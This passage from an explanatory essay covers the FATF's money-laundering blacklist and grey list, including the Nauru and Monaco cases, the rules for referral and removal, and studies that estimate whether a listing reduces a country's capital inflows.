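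This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that direct American pressure mattered more than the listing. The FATF's countermeasures were still in force in 2003, and the American ban had already made the licences less valuable. Nauru was also close to bankruptcy and increasingly dependent on Australia, which had paid it since 2001 to hold asylum seekers. The Treasury never made its proposed section 311 ban final, so any effect section 311 had must have come from the threat of a ban.

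Comparing the expected loss (pL) with the cost of compliance (C) helps explain why Nauru was slow. A large offshore centre might earn $300 million a year from investment funds with ordinary customers and $30 million from customers who want secrecy. Compliance would cost it the $30 million plus $10 million for supervisors. If pressure would drive away 30 per cent of the fund business, L is $90 million, and the centre complies as soon as p exceeds 44 per cent. A small island might have no financial business except selling secretive banks for $2 million a year. Compliance would cost it the whole $2 million, and pressure aimed at that business could not cost it more. Since p cannot exceed 1, pL never exceeds C.

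Pressure can move such an island only if it reaches something besides the offshore trade. The Treasury's proposal did so because it covered every bank licensed in Nauru, including the one that served the islanders. Ukraine had a large ordinary economy to protect. In December 2002 it faced both FATF countermeasures and a section 311 finding. It amended its laws within weeks, and the FATF ended the countermeasures in February 2003.

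### Coercion, reputation or persuasion?

Scholars have explained the wider pattern of compliance in three ways. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, attributes it to coercion by great powers. Once the United States and the European Union agreed on a standard, he argues, smaller countries had to adopt it or risk losing access to the largest markets. Russia, the Philippines and Nauru all passed laws just before the September 2001 deadline, which supports his account. The FATF called for countermeasures against only three of 23 jurisdictions, but this is consistent with coercion because a threat that works need not be carried out. His account explains less well why many countries adopted similar laws when the FATF had neither reviewed nor threatened them. It also doesn't easily explain why Myanmar eventually changed its laws. Myanmar was already under heavy American sanctions, and it stayed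 on the list longer than any country with more to lose.

Jason Sharman, who studies offshore finance, argues that the listing itself did the damage. A financial centre depends on its reputation, and banks and investors who see it on a blacklist may leave without being ordered to by a government. This would explain why seven jurisdictions legislated within four months, before the FATF had called for any countermeasures. But the G7 governments had issued their warnings to banks two weeks after the list appeared, so the jurisdictions could equally have been responding to those governments. Sharman's argument also explains little about Nauru, whose customers had not chosen it for its reputation. Later statistical studies disagree on whether listed countries lost money, though the fear of losing it may have been enough to make them act.

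Rainer Hülsse and Nance emphasise persuasion. Hülsse argues that the FATF first had to convince governments that money laundering was a problem and that it concerned them. Nance points to peer reviews, in which members compared their national experience, and finds that the FATF's influence was more contested and its progress less consistent when members abandoned this approach. Their account best fits the 1990s, when most members changed their laws without any public threat, and it helps explain why countries that faced no threat adopted the same standards. It explains the timing of reforms poorly. Austria kept its anonymous savings books through ten years of discussion, then legislated against them within four months of an ultimatum, and more convincing arguments are unlikely to account for such a sudden change.

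Threats therefore best explain when the laggards acted, though persuasion is the better explanation for how the standards spread so far beyond them. We cannot tell from these years how much of the threat lay in the stigma of being listed and how much in the power of the governments behind it, because the same governments wrote the list and warned the banks.

### Why the FATF dropped the exercise

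The FATF reviewed no new jurisdictions in the exercise after 2001, even though the list had led to new laws faster than anything it had tried before. Small financial centres objected that a club of mostly rich countries was judging them by rules they had no part in making. They could also point to double standards. Anonymous accounts were among the 25 criteria, yet Austria, which had millions of them, was a member when the FATF adopted the criteria. Zagaris describes how American regulators proposed in 1998 that banks set up "Know Your Customer" programmes, then withdrew the proposal the next year when both left and right opposed it. Members had a vote on the verdict when they were evaluated, and the FATF published only summaries of their evaluations, though they still had to answer to their peers and the FATF had publicly threatened two of them.

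The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank gave these objections weight. Nearly every country belongs to both, including those on the list, and their assessments of financial systems were supposed to be voluntary, cooperative and uniform. After September 2001 the FATF wanted them to assess controls on money laundering too, which would extend its standards to far more countries than it could visit itself. In 2002 the two institutions agreed to a one-year trial, on the understanding that the FATF would not begin another round of blacklisting during it. The three bodies adopted a common method of assessment, and the arrangement became permanent in 2004. That May the FATF's ministers approved a new mandate, which, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), included stronger cooperation with both institutions and closer relations with non-member countries.

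Hülsse concludes that even a club needs legitimacy among outsiders if it wants them to carry out its rules. Banks and officials in non-member countries had to do the daily work of checking customers and reporting suspicions, and a resentful government could pass a law and then not enforce it. The FATF also needed the list less by then, because most of the large offshore centres had come off it by 2002 and the United States could act alone under section 311.

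The FATF soon resumed listing. De Koker's *FATF greylisting* (2024) traces the present blacklist and grey list to the 2000–2006 exercise and to the system of mutual evaluations built on the common method of 2002.

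## 2007–2026: How a country enters and leaves the grey list

In 2007 the FATF gave its listing work to a new committee, the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), and since 2010 the FATF has published a grey list alongside the blacklist. Most cases now start from a country's ratings in a mutual evaluation instead of members' experience with that country. By the time a country joins the grey list, its government has normally accepted a reform plan.

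### Two sets of ratings

Evaluators rate a country's technical compliance with each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They separately rate its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, including supervising banks, prosecuting launderers and confiscating criminal proceeds.

The evaluators' report goes to the plenary, the meeting of FATF delegations held every February, June and October. Under the procedure the FATF (2022) drew up before the current round, delegations usually agree on about five key issues in advance and debate the report for three or four hours. The country under review makes an opening statement. The plenary can change the evaluators' text, but only by consensus.

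The FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024. It planned a six-year cycle and gave countries three years after an evaluation to fix their deficiencies (FATF, 2022). Each report now includes a roadmap of "key recommended actions", the reforms the evaluators consider most important. A member that has not completed its roadmap after three years can expect a high-level mission to its ministers, then a public statement and possibly suspension. The FATF adopted fifth-round reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 and on Canada and Turkey in June (FATF, 2026).

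### Who gets referred

Countries with very poor ratings do not get three years. Under the procedures that the FATF (2024) issued in October 2024, the plenary refers a country to the ICRG if any of the following is true:

- 15 or more of its 40 technical ratings are partially compliant or non-compliant;
- it has such a rating on three or more of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions;
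- nine or more of its 11 effectiveness ratings are low or moderate, and at least two of these are low;
- six or more of its effectiveness ratings are low.

Suppose a country with good laws receives two low, seven moderate and two substantial ratings for effectiveness. The FATF refers it because nine ratings are low or moderate, including two that are low. If the plenary had raised one of the low ratings to moderate, the country would have faced closer monitoring instead of referral. Governments near a threshold therefore have good reason to contest individual ratings.

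A country can enter the process in two other ways. Any delegation can nominate a country based on direct and specific knowledge of a serious problem, for example that the country consistently fails to help foreign investigators. A country also faces review if it refuses to take part in the FATF or a regional body, or to publish its evaluation on time.

Referral does not always lead to active review, because the ICRG concentrates on countries whose failures could matter to the international financial system. Under the new criteria that the FATF (2024) announced in October 2024, a referred country has priority if it is an FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if its financial assets exceed $10 billion. The FATF measures these assets by broad money, roughly the cash and bank deposits in the economy. The other referred countries stay in a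 pool supervised by their regional bodies, but the ICRG can take up any of their cases later.

The FATF also wanted to ease the pressure on the least developed countries, a United Nations category of very poor states, and expected that its changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the coming cycle. But its procedures protect these countries less firmly than its announcement does. In the announcement, a least developed country is not a priority unless the FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk, whereas under the procedures, one with more than $10 billion in assets goes into the pool only if the ICRG reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. A single determined delegation might therefore be able to keep such a country under active review, though the country would normally get two years to improve before a listing decision.

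It is too early to judge the reform from the grey list itself. The new criteria apply to the fifth round, and all four countries that joined the list in 2026 were evaluated in 2024, under the older rules.

### From observation to listing

Most countries under active review get a 12-month observation period. A Joint Group of officials, some from the country's own region, then rates each key action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. Laws count only if they are in force. If the country has fully or largely addressed every action, it leaves the process without appearing on the grey list. This rewards early reform, since the government knows in advance what it must do and when the group will judge it.

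If work remains, the group revises the roadmap in consultation with the government and sets a deadline for each action. The FATF also asks for a high-level political commitment, because much of the work may need parliament, the courts and several ministries. After the plenary adopts the revised roadmap, the FATF publicly names the country as being under increased monitoring. In its public statements, the FATF calls the agreed roadmap an action plan.

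The consensus rule can help or hurt a country. If the Joint Group agrees on a proposal, the plenary needs consensus to change it, so the country's allies cannot rewrite its roadmap on their own. But the FATF also needs consensus to adopt a public statement, so in principle a determined member could keep a country off the list. Once a country is listed, deadlock preserves the status quo, including the text of the existing public statement, and the country stays on the list.

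### Progress reports, a two-day visit and removal

A listed country reports at every second plenary unless one of its early deadlines falls sooner. Once it has missed the deadlines for most of its actions, it reports at every plenary. After about a year, the ICRG reviews the country's overall progress, which it can find insufficient if the country has missed most of its deadlines or stopped cooperating.

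When the ICRG finds that a country has completed its plan, it recommends an on-site visit. A team of at least five people goes, usually for two days. They meet a minister, officials and private companies, and where relevant they visit the financial intelligence unit, the office that analyses reports of suspicious transactions. They must establish that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to sustain them. Two days are hardly enough to re-examine a financial system, so the visit mainly confirms what the Joint Group has learned from earlier reports. The ICRG considers the team's findings at its next meeting, and the plenary decides whether to remove the country from the list.

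Syria and Yemen both made their commitments in February 2010, and the FATF found in June 2014 that they had completed their plans. Both are still on the grey list because the security situation has never allowed the FATF to visit. Their listing may reflect war more than the state of their laws, although laws passed before 2014 are weak evidence of what two war-torn states enforce today.

### What the FATF asks on each list

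In its grey-list statement of June 2026, the FATF (2026) asked other countries only to consider its findings in their own risk analysis and to avoid disrupting humanitarian aid, legitimate charity work or remittances (money migrants send home). The blacklist has two levels, and the FATF makes stronger requests at each.

| Status | What the FATF asks other countries to do | Jurisdictions after October 2026 |
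|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Take the findings into account | 18, listed below |
| Blacklist, lower level | Apply enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
| Blacklist, upper level | Impose countermeasures | Iran, North Korea |

The FATF can move a country to the lower level of the blacklist if the country refuses to commit to a roadmap or makes too little progress on one. If the country still does not act, the FATF can call for countermeasures. The commitment is therefore only partly voluntary, because refusing to make it risks a worse listing.

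FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, describes the demands on each blacklisted country. The FATF wants governments to end their banks' correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close any North Korean branches or subsidiaries and limit other financial dealings. For Iran, possible countermeasures include restrictions on opening branches and representative offices. Iran reported in September 2026 that it had set up a framework for handling foreign requests to freeze assets. The FATF called this limited progress and objected that Iranian law still did not adequately criminalise terrorist financing. It has offered to consider suspending countermeasures if Iran ratifies and properly implements the United Nations conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing.

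Myanmar may be next to face countermeasures, which the FATF will consider if the country makes no progress by February 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). The FATF has also pressed Myanmar about the large-scale fraud and scam operations based there.

### Monaco, 2022–2026

Monaco is not an FATF member. It belongs to MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's body for evaluating controls on money laundering and one of the nine regional bodies. MONEYVAL's experts visited Monaco from 21 February to 4 March 2022, and MONEYVAL adopted their report that December (MONEYVAL, 2022). MONEYVAL called this a fifth-round evaluation, but it numbers its rounds separately from the FATF, whose own fifth round had not yet begun.

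The report on Monaco was mixed. Csúri (2023), in *MONEYVAL*, lists several areas in which Monaco was moderately effective, including its understanding of risk and its use of financial intelligence. But supervision, money laundering prosecutions and confiscation needed fundamental improvements, according to the Council of Europe's *Monaco should step up its efforts to investigate and prosecute money laundering*. Monegasque courts also refused half of all extradition requests because they narrowly interpreted the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. BNN Bloomberg's *Monaco falls short in fighting financial crime, watchdog says* reported that company ownership records were largely incomplete and that reports of suspicious transactions arrived months late.

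The most telling criticism in the summary of MONEYVAL's *Fifth Round Mutual Evaluation Report* (2022) was that Monaco had convicted no one of laundering money for others, although it had obtained some convictions for laundering foreign proceeds. This matters because a financial centre like Monaco attracts money from crimes committed elsewhere, often with the help of professionals who had no part in those crimes. Monaco also ordered very few confiscations.

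Monaco then had time to improve before the FATF decided whether to list it. By June 2024 it had set up a new authority that combined financial intelligence with supervision and had strengthened its measures against terrorist financing, as the FATF acknowledged in a statement republished by the Government of Monaco. The FATF still placed Monaco on the grey list on 28 June, along with Venezuela, and removed Jamaica and Turkey, according to MTV Lebanon's *Global watchdog adds Monaco to money laundering 'grey list'* (2024).

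Monaco's action plan had six items:

- improve its understanding of the risks from money laundering and from income tax fraud committed abroad;
- send more requests to other countries to identify and seize criminal assets, and sustain the increase;
- punish breaches of the rules on money laundering controls and company ownership more firmly;
- finish staffing the financial intelligence unit, and get better and faster reports of suspicious transactions;
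- make the courts more efficient, with more investigating judges and prosecutors and with penalties that deter launderers;
- seize more property suspected of coming from crime.

Monaco's timetable ran until January 2026, with checkpoints in May and September 2025, according to HelloMonaco's *Monaco placed on the FATF "gray list"*. Monaco made the legal changes quickly. In December 2024, it obtained new ratings on 15 of the 40 Recommendations, according to the FATF's *Monaco* page. The Government of Monaco says this brought its positive ratings to 39.

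Monaco nevertheless spent another 22 months on the list. Most of the six items required police, courts and supervisors to act, so better laws alone were not enough. In June 2026, five months after the timetable ended, the FATF initially found that Monaco had substantially completed the plan. The on-site team had to confirm that the reforms were now part of the institutions' everyday work, according to the Government of Monaco's *FATF Plenary reaches preliminary conclusion*. The FATF removed Monaco from the list on 30 October 2026, more than four and a half years after the evaluators' visit.

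In the 1990s, Japan could satisfy the Basel capital accord by reporting ratios that overstated its banks' strength. Monaco could not leave the grey list just by passing new laws, so the test of effectiveness made cosmetic compliance harder, though still possible. A government can send more requests abroad and seize more assets without catching a larger share of the dirty money, and nobody can measure that share because the total is unknown.

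### The grey list after October 2026

The FATF added four countries to the grey list in 2026 and removed six.

| Plenary | Added | Removed | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None | 22 |
| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia | 22 |
| October 2026 | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | 18 |

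Of the six countries, Algeria spent the least time on the list, at 20 months, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo the most, at four years. The average was about two and a half years. That average understates how long a listing can last because it leaves out the countries still on the list.

| Commitment made | Jurisdictions still listed | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Syria, Yemen | Plans completed by 2014, no visit possible |
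| June 2021 | Haiti, South Sudan | All deadlines past |
| June 2023 | Cameroon, Vietnam | All deadlines past |
| February 2024 | Kenya | Work continuing |
| June 2024 | Venezuela | Work continuing |
| October 2024 | Angola, Lebanon | Work continuing |
| February 2025 | Laos, Nepal | Work continuing |
| June 2025 | Bolivia, British Virgin Islands | Work continuing |
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | Newly listed |
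| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Newly listed |

Vietnam is the grey-listed country closest to the blacklist. Its plan has ten items, from understanding risk better to regulating virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, and the last deadline passed in May 2025. In June 2026 the FATF strongly urged Vietnam to finish the work. In October it expressed significant concern at the pace and said it would consider next steps unless Vietnam made tangible improvements by the next plenary, in February 2027. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, reported that the FATF had put Vietnam "on notice". Under its procedures, the FATF could next call for enhanced due diligence, which would put Vietnam on the same level as Myanmar.

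Missing a deadline evidently has no automatic consequence, since Vietnam was 17 months late when it received this warning. South Sudan had also missed all its deadlines, and the FATF called its progress limited, but in June 2026 the FATF only encouraged it to continue and to show stronger commitment. Treating the two differently may be sensible. Vietnam has a functioning state and a large export economy, so a threat could change its government's priorities, whereas South Sudan may be unable to do much more. But this also makes the chance of escalation depend on the FATF's judgement of why a country is late, which other governments may find hard to predict.

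### Large economies, Russia and the charge of bias

The grey list has included large or wealthy countries. Turkey was on it from October 2021 to June 2024, the United Arab Emirates from March 2022 to February 2024, and South Africa from February 2023 to October 2025. Turkey and South Africa are also FATF members. Two European Union countries, Croatia and Bulgaria, were both on the list in October 2023 (Agence Europe, *FATF adds Bulgaria to its list of high-risk countries under increased monitoring*).

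Critics can still point out that no G7 country has ever been on the list, and that none of the 18 jurisdictions now on it is an FATF member, though Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Co-operation Council, which is. Small financial centres made a similar complaint about the first blacklist. The referral thresholds are also based on the quality of a country's laws and institutions, not on how much dirty money passes through it. A poor state with few trained investigators can therefore fail even if launderers rarely use it, while a major financial centre can handle far more criminal money and pass. A listing may then burden people who had no part in the laundering.

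A second complaint is that members use the process against their rivals. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that their government's efforts had kept Pakistan there. Pakistan's government took this as confirmation that India was politicising the FATF. The remark does not show that Pakistan had met the requirements for removal, because Jaishankar had a domestic audience to impress and no member can list a country alone. But once a country is listed, a rival can help keep it there by withholding consensus.

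Russia raises the opposite concern, that political considerations protect some countries. The FATF suspended Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension remained in force in 2026, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF calls for enhanced due diligence and countermeasures*. Ukraine has repeatedly called for Russia to be blacklisted as well, but Russia is on neither list. Suspension keeps Russian officials out of meetings, but if the FATF blacklisted Russia, it would ask banks everywhere to treat Russian business as high-risk. Listing requires consensus, which is difficult to reach when a large country has friends among the members.

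The FATF answers charges of bias mainly by pointing to its procedures. Every evaluated country faces the same numerical thresholds, and equal treatment is a stated principle of the process. The FATF also describes the reviews as led by peers, with experts from the region and around the world helping each country direct its limited resources to where they matter most. The 2024 criteria go further by giving priority to FATF members and rich countries that meet the referral thresholds, and by normally sparing the poorest countries.

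The new criteria are a reasonable response to the complaint about poor countries, and by adopting them the FATF in effect conceded that the old ones had caught too many of these countries. They do less to limit political influence. Fixed thresholds restrict what a hostile government can do before an evaluation, but governments with a seat at the FATF still have a say when officials decide whether a rating should be low or moderate, whether a reform is "largely" complete and whether a late country deserves more time.

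### How the lists acquire legal force

The effect of a listing depends partly on national law, which varies widely. In October 2026, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau told financial institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their obligations and risk-based policies, Newsroom America reported.

Britain used to require enhanced due diligence on customers and transactions from countries on either FATF list. Since 30 June 2026, the automatic requirement has covered only blacklisted countries, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026).

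The number of countries subject to it fell from 25 to three that day. HM Treasury says businesses must still make extra checks wherever they find a high risk, and a grey listing can be one reason for judging the risk high.

The FATF does not request enhanced due diligence for grey-listed countries, but the European Union usually requires it. Under the EU's anti-money-laundering directive, the European Commission keeps a list of high-risk third countries, meaning countries outside the EU whose weak controls threaten the EU's financial system. The Commission normally adds any non-EU country that appears on either FATF list, and banks and other regulated businesses in all 27 member states must then apply enhanced due diligence to dealings with that country. Bulgaria and Croatia avoided this when they were grey-listed because the EU does not put its own members on the list.

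The Commission can also list a country that the FATF has not, and in December 2025 it decided to add Russia. So even if a government cannot get consensus in the FATF, the authorities of a large market may still act alone, as the United States did under section 311.

The EU list tends to lag behind the FATF's, because the Commission has to prepare a legal act and the European Parliament and the member states can reject it. The United Arab Emirates left the grey list in February 2024, but Parliament blocked the Commission's first attempt to remove it from the EU list, and it stayed there until the summer of 2025. Monaco had been on the grey list for about a year when the Commission proposed adding it to the EU list in June 2025. It was still on the EU list the day the FATF removed it from the grey list, and will stay there until the Commission takes a separate decision, as Brodie (2026) points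 out in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*.

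## 2009–2026: Studies of whether a listing costs a country money

The FATF asks other countries only to take a grey listing into account. If a listed country loses money, it is because banks, investors or other governments chose to act. Researchers have tried to measure the loss since 2009, and their estimates range from no loss to a drop in foreign capital on the scale of a financial crisis.

### Market enforcement

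In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse explains how a list could cost a country money without anyone ordering banks to act, a mechanism Morse calls market enforcement. A bank in New York or London cannot inspect the supervisors of every country it deals with, so it treats countries on the FATF's list as risky. It lends them less, charges them more or closes accounts. Banks in the listed country lose foreign funding and lobby their government to satisfy the FATF. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), Morse argues that the FATF has enlisted global banks this way to keep dirty money out. Industry groups in the Philippines and Thailand, for example, pushed for reform because they feared the lists.

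The theory applies only if banks regard the FATF as a credible judge and the country is competing for foreign money. Less money should then flow into the country after its listing, and the fall should be largest where the economy depends most on foreign finance.

Listing could also attract money, because launderers looking for weak controls might use the list as a guide. The economist Donato Masciandaro has suggested that listing may work as advertising. If some customers leave and others arrive, the total may hardly change.

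Listed countries differ from others even before they are listed. Their institutions are often weak, which would keep some investors away in any case. Most researchers therefore compare a country with itself before and after listing. This removes permanent differences between countries, but the effects of a coup or debt crisis in the same year can still be mistaken for an effect of the listing.

### Early tests with mixed results

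In *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?*, Kudrle (2009) examined eight measures of banking activity in 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007. He used a statistical model to forecast each measure from its own past values, and checked whether the actual figures departed from the forecast when a haven joined or left a blacklist. He included the FATF's blacklist of 2000–2006 and two OECD lists of tax havens. The results varied widely, and banking activity sometimes grew after a listing. Kudrle concluded that investors were probably responding to other things. However, tax havens may be an unusual test, because some of their customers had come for the secrecy that the FATF objected to.

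*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, reviews several other early studies. One covered 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries from 2000 to 2006, seven of them listed, and found that foreign direct investment fell by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of GDP. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro studied bank flows in 126 countries. According to a summary by the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre, none of their regressions showed a statistically significant effect (one too large to attribute to chance by the usual standard). They concluded that listing generally carried no stigma.

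Balakina and her colleagues used annual data, which can easily hide a short disruption. If a country normally receives $100 million a quarter and a listing cuts one quarter's inflow by 20 per cent, the total for the year falls by only 5 per cent. Many countries' capital flows vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used monthly data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send one another payment instructions, to count payments between customers in different countries from 2004 to 2014. After a country was added to the grey list, the rest of the world sent it 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. The number it sent abroad did not change.

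The fall supports the theory of market enforcement, but its pattern is odd. A foreign bank worried about laundering should worry most about money coming out of the listed country, yet those payments held up. Payments from other countries with weak controls were also more likely to fall, although the theory predicts the strongest reaction from strictly supervised banks. Banks in weakly supervised countries may be anxious to protect their own correspondent accounts, or some launderers may have changed their routes. Collin and colleagues found only limited evidence of effects on trade or other flows. They also counted payments, so losing many small transfers could produce the same fall that losing a few large ones would produce in data on value.

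### Two large estimates

Morse tested the theory using quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, roughly what a country's banks owe to lenders and depositors abroad. Morse compared each country's liabilities while it was on an FATF list with its liabilities at other times, allowing for a general trend and seven other influences, including inflation, economic growth and public debt.

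The estimated effect of listing was −0.157. Because the model uses the natural logarithm of liabilities, this number has to be converted into a percentage:

liabilities when listed ÷ liabilities when not listed = e^(−0.157) = 0.855

Banks' foreign liabilities were about 14.5 per cent lower while a country was listed, so a banking system that would otherwise owe $10 billion abroad would owe $8.55 billion. The margin of error is about 7 to 22 per cent. The central estimate is large for a list that doesn't require anyone to do anything. By comparison, the median country's bank liabilities fell by about 10 per cent in the worldwide crisis of 2007–2009.

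Kida and Paetzold studied all kinds of foreign capital flowing into 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, although gaps in the data left 81 countries, 28 of which had been on the list. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a margin of error from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as bank loans all fell. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, the estimated reduction is $760 million per quarter.

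The main difficulty was deciding which other factors to control for. Interest rates, exchange rates, credit ratings and commodity prices all affect capital flows, and each can enter a model in many forms. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate variables. They used double-selection lasso, which first picks the variables that best predict capital inflows, then separately picks those that best predict listing. The final model includes every variable picked in either step. This makes it harder to overlook something that affects both inflows and listing, or to choose the variables that happen to give a striking result.

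Their result depends on how long an effect they looked for. They treated the quarter of listing and up to four quarters on either side as the event.

| Quarters counted on each side of listing | Estimated fall in inflows, % of quarterly GDP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 8.2 |

In a separate chart, inflows fell sharply around the listing date and then recovered quickly. If the listing caused that fall, averaging over more quarters should make the estimate smaller, but it grew. Kida and Paetzold acknowledge that a wide window may pick up other events, but also suggest that some investors may act early or late. Listing quarters made up only about 0.7 per cent of their observations, so a few countries in trouble could have strongly influenced the estimate. Its size is another reason for doubt, because only about a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in their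 data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

### Morse's model with more countries

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) re-examined Morse's data in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* and found that most of it had dropped out of the analysis. They published a fuller version in 2024.

Morse had collected 3,288 observations, each covering one country in one quarter, but the statistical software discarded any observation that was missing one or more of the seven control variables. Only 656 observations, or 20 per cent, remained. The number of listed countries fell from 47 to ten, and some of those ten had no usable data for any quarter off the list, so the model could not compare them before and after listing.

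This matters if the countries with complete data differ from the rest. Case-Ruchala and Nance therefore changed the model one step at a time.

| Version of the model | Observations | Coefficient on listing | Implied change in liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model | 656 | −0.157 | −14.5% |
| Same observations, without the seven controls | 656 | −0.148 | −13.8% |
| All countries with data on liabilities, without the controls | 2,680 | −0.029 | −2.9%, not significant |
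| Controls restored, with gaps filled by estimates | 2,500 | +0.047 | +4.8%, not significant |

Removing the controls from the small sample hardly changed the result, so they seemed to make little difference. Adding the missing countries then made the effect almost disappear. The margin of error for the 2,680 observations runs from a fall of about 6 per cent to a rise of about 1 per cent, so on this model an average fall of 14.5 per cent is very unlikely. The comparison is weaker if the controls matter more in the countries that were originally left out, as they might. Filling in the missing figures is only a partial remedy, because the estimated figures may be wrong.

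Countries also join the list at different dates, which can bias the usual method of comparison. Suppose Country A joins in 2012 and its bank liabilities are still declining in 2014, from $85 million to $75 million. Country B joins in 2014, and its liabilities fall from $100 million to $90 million that year. A third country, never listed, stays at $100 million. Listing appears to reduce B's liabilities by $10 million if B is compared with the third country, but by nothing if B is compared with A, whose liabilities fell by the same amount. The usual method mixes both comparisons, so it can understate the effect or even get its direction wrong.

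In the 2024 version, Case-Ruchala and Nance extended the period to 2000–2020 and used a newer method that compares each group of newly listed countries only with countries that were never listed. They again found no significant effect on bank liabilities, and none on purchases of shares and bonds, direct investment or World Bank aid.

These later results are much less precise. For quarterly bank liabilities the estimate was −0.0996, a fall of about 9 per cent, with a margin of error from a 35 per cent fall to a 26 per cent rise. Both Morse's 14.5 per cent and zero lie well inside that range. The newer method removes a source of bias, but because only a few countries joined the list on any one date, it leaves too little data to detect even a large effect. The two authors did not claim to have proved that listing has no effect, only that the claim of a systematic effect is hard to justify.

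### A "rational myth"

Case-Ruchala and Nance also asked how banks use the lists. They interviewed a few specialists, mostly from companies that help banks check their customers, and found that the FATF's lists compete with many others. In an earlier study, a compliance officer described 35 pages of list titles, 12 to a page. Banks can also buy detailed profiles of individual customers, which are often more useful than a judgment about a whole country. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 global banks, has a questionnaire of 107 questions for checking correspondent banks. Nine of the questions mention the FATF, but none is about its lists.

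If the lists influence banks so little, governments' efforts to stay off them need explaining. One official told Jason Sharman, a scholar of offshore finance, that the prospect of a blacklisting concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth", a term from the sociology of organisations. The FATF has experts, a long manual and formal ratings, so people assume its process works as designed. Governments reform to avoid a loss they expect, and others see the reforms and conclude that the threat must be real. The political scientist Jeff Colgan similarly argues that governments treat OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, as a powerful cartel although it has little control over the world oil price.

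Governments respond to the loss they expect, so a false belief that listing costs a country money could be as effective as a real penalty, and much cheaper for the people of the listed country.

The fear may be more than a myth. The countries with most to lose may reform early and never appear on the list. The listed countries would then be the ones banks care least about, and a small average effect among them would be weak evidence about the threat to the others. The two authors reply that they measured the decisions of banks, which are separate from the governments that might reform early. But governments still influence which countries are listed, and so which countries' banks and investors end up in the data.

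If the belief that a listing costs a country money were a myth, experience should also weaken it. Panama has been on an FATF list three times, and its finance ministry could have noticed if nothing happened. But it could equally have been misled, because a ministry that sees capital flows fall after a listing doesn't know what they would have done otherwise.

### Looking for a drop on the day of listing

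The newest study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank, reports a smaller loss. It combines quarterly data on capital flows, foreign exchange and bank payment messages for 86 countries, 45 of which had been listed. Inflows of capital and bank payments fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around a listing. Outflows tended to rise, but less consistently.

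One of their methods, double machine learning, works with surprises. A computer model first predicts a country's inflows in a given quarter from interest rates, credit ratings and other conditions. A second model predicts from the same information how likely the quarter is to fall near a listing. The researchers then check whether inflows are unexpectedly low when a listing is unexpected:

effect = sum of (listing surprise × inflow surprise) ÷ sum of (listing surprise)²

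Suppose the models predict inflows of 5 per cent of GDP and a 10 per cent chance of a listing. The country is then listed, and inflows are 3 per cent. The inflow surprise is −2 and the listing surprise is 0.9, so this observation alone would give an estimated effect of −2 ÷ 0.9, or about −2.2 per cent of GDP. The real calculation uses thousands of observations, and the models make predictions only for countries they were not trained on, so the predictions cannot simply repeat the training data. The method can detect complicated relationships that a lasso would miss, but it cannot account for anything unmeasured, such as a political scandal that frightens investors at the same time as a listing.

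With this method, capital inflows fell by 2.3 per cent of quarterly GDP and bank payments into the country by 1.8 per cent. Lagarda and Verastegui also used double-selection lasso, which gave somewhat larger falls with the full set of controls but no significant effect without controls. The estimated effect grew when they added American interest rates. This is puzzling because those rates are the same for every country each quarter, and the model already included a separate average for each quarter. The effect may therefore have grown because some observations dropped out of the sample, a problem that also affected Morse's estimate.

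Their other main method, regression discontinuity in time, tests for a sudden jump in inflows at listing. They fit one line to inflows in the year before listing and another from the quarter of listing onwards, giving most weight to the quarters closest to listing. If inflows had drifted down from 6.0 to 5.7 per cent of GDP, the first line might predict 5.6 per cent for the listing quarter. If the second line starts at 4.3 per cent, the jump is −1.3 percentage points. A slow decline in the economy should affect the slope of the lines but not produce a jump.

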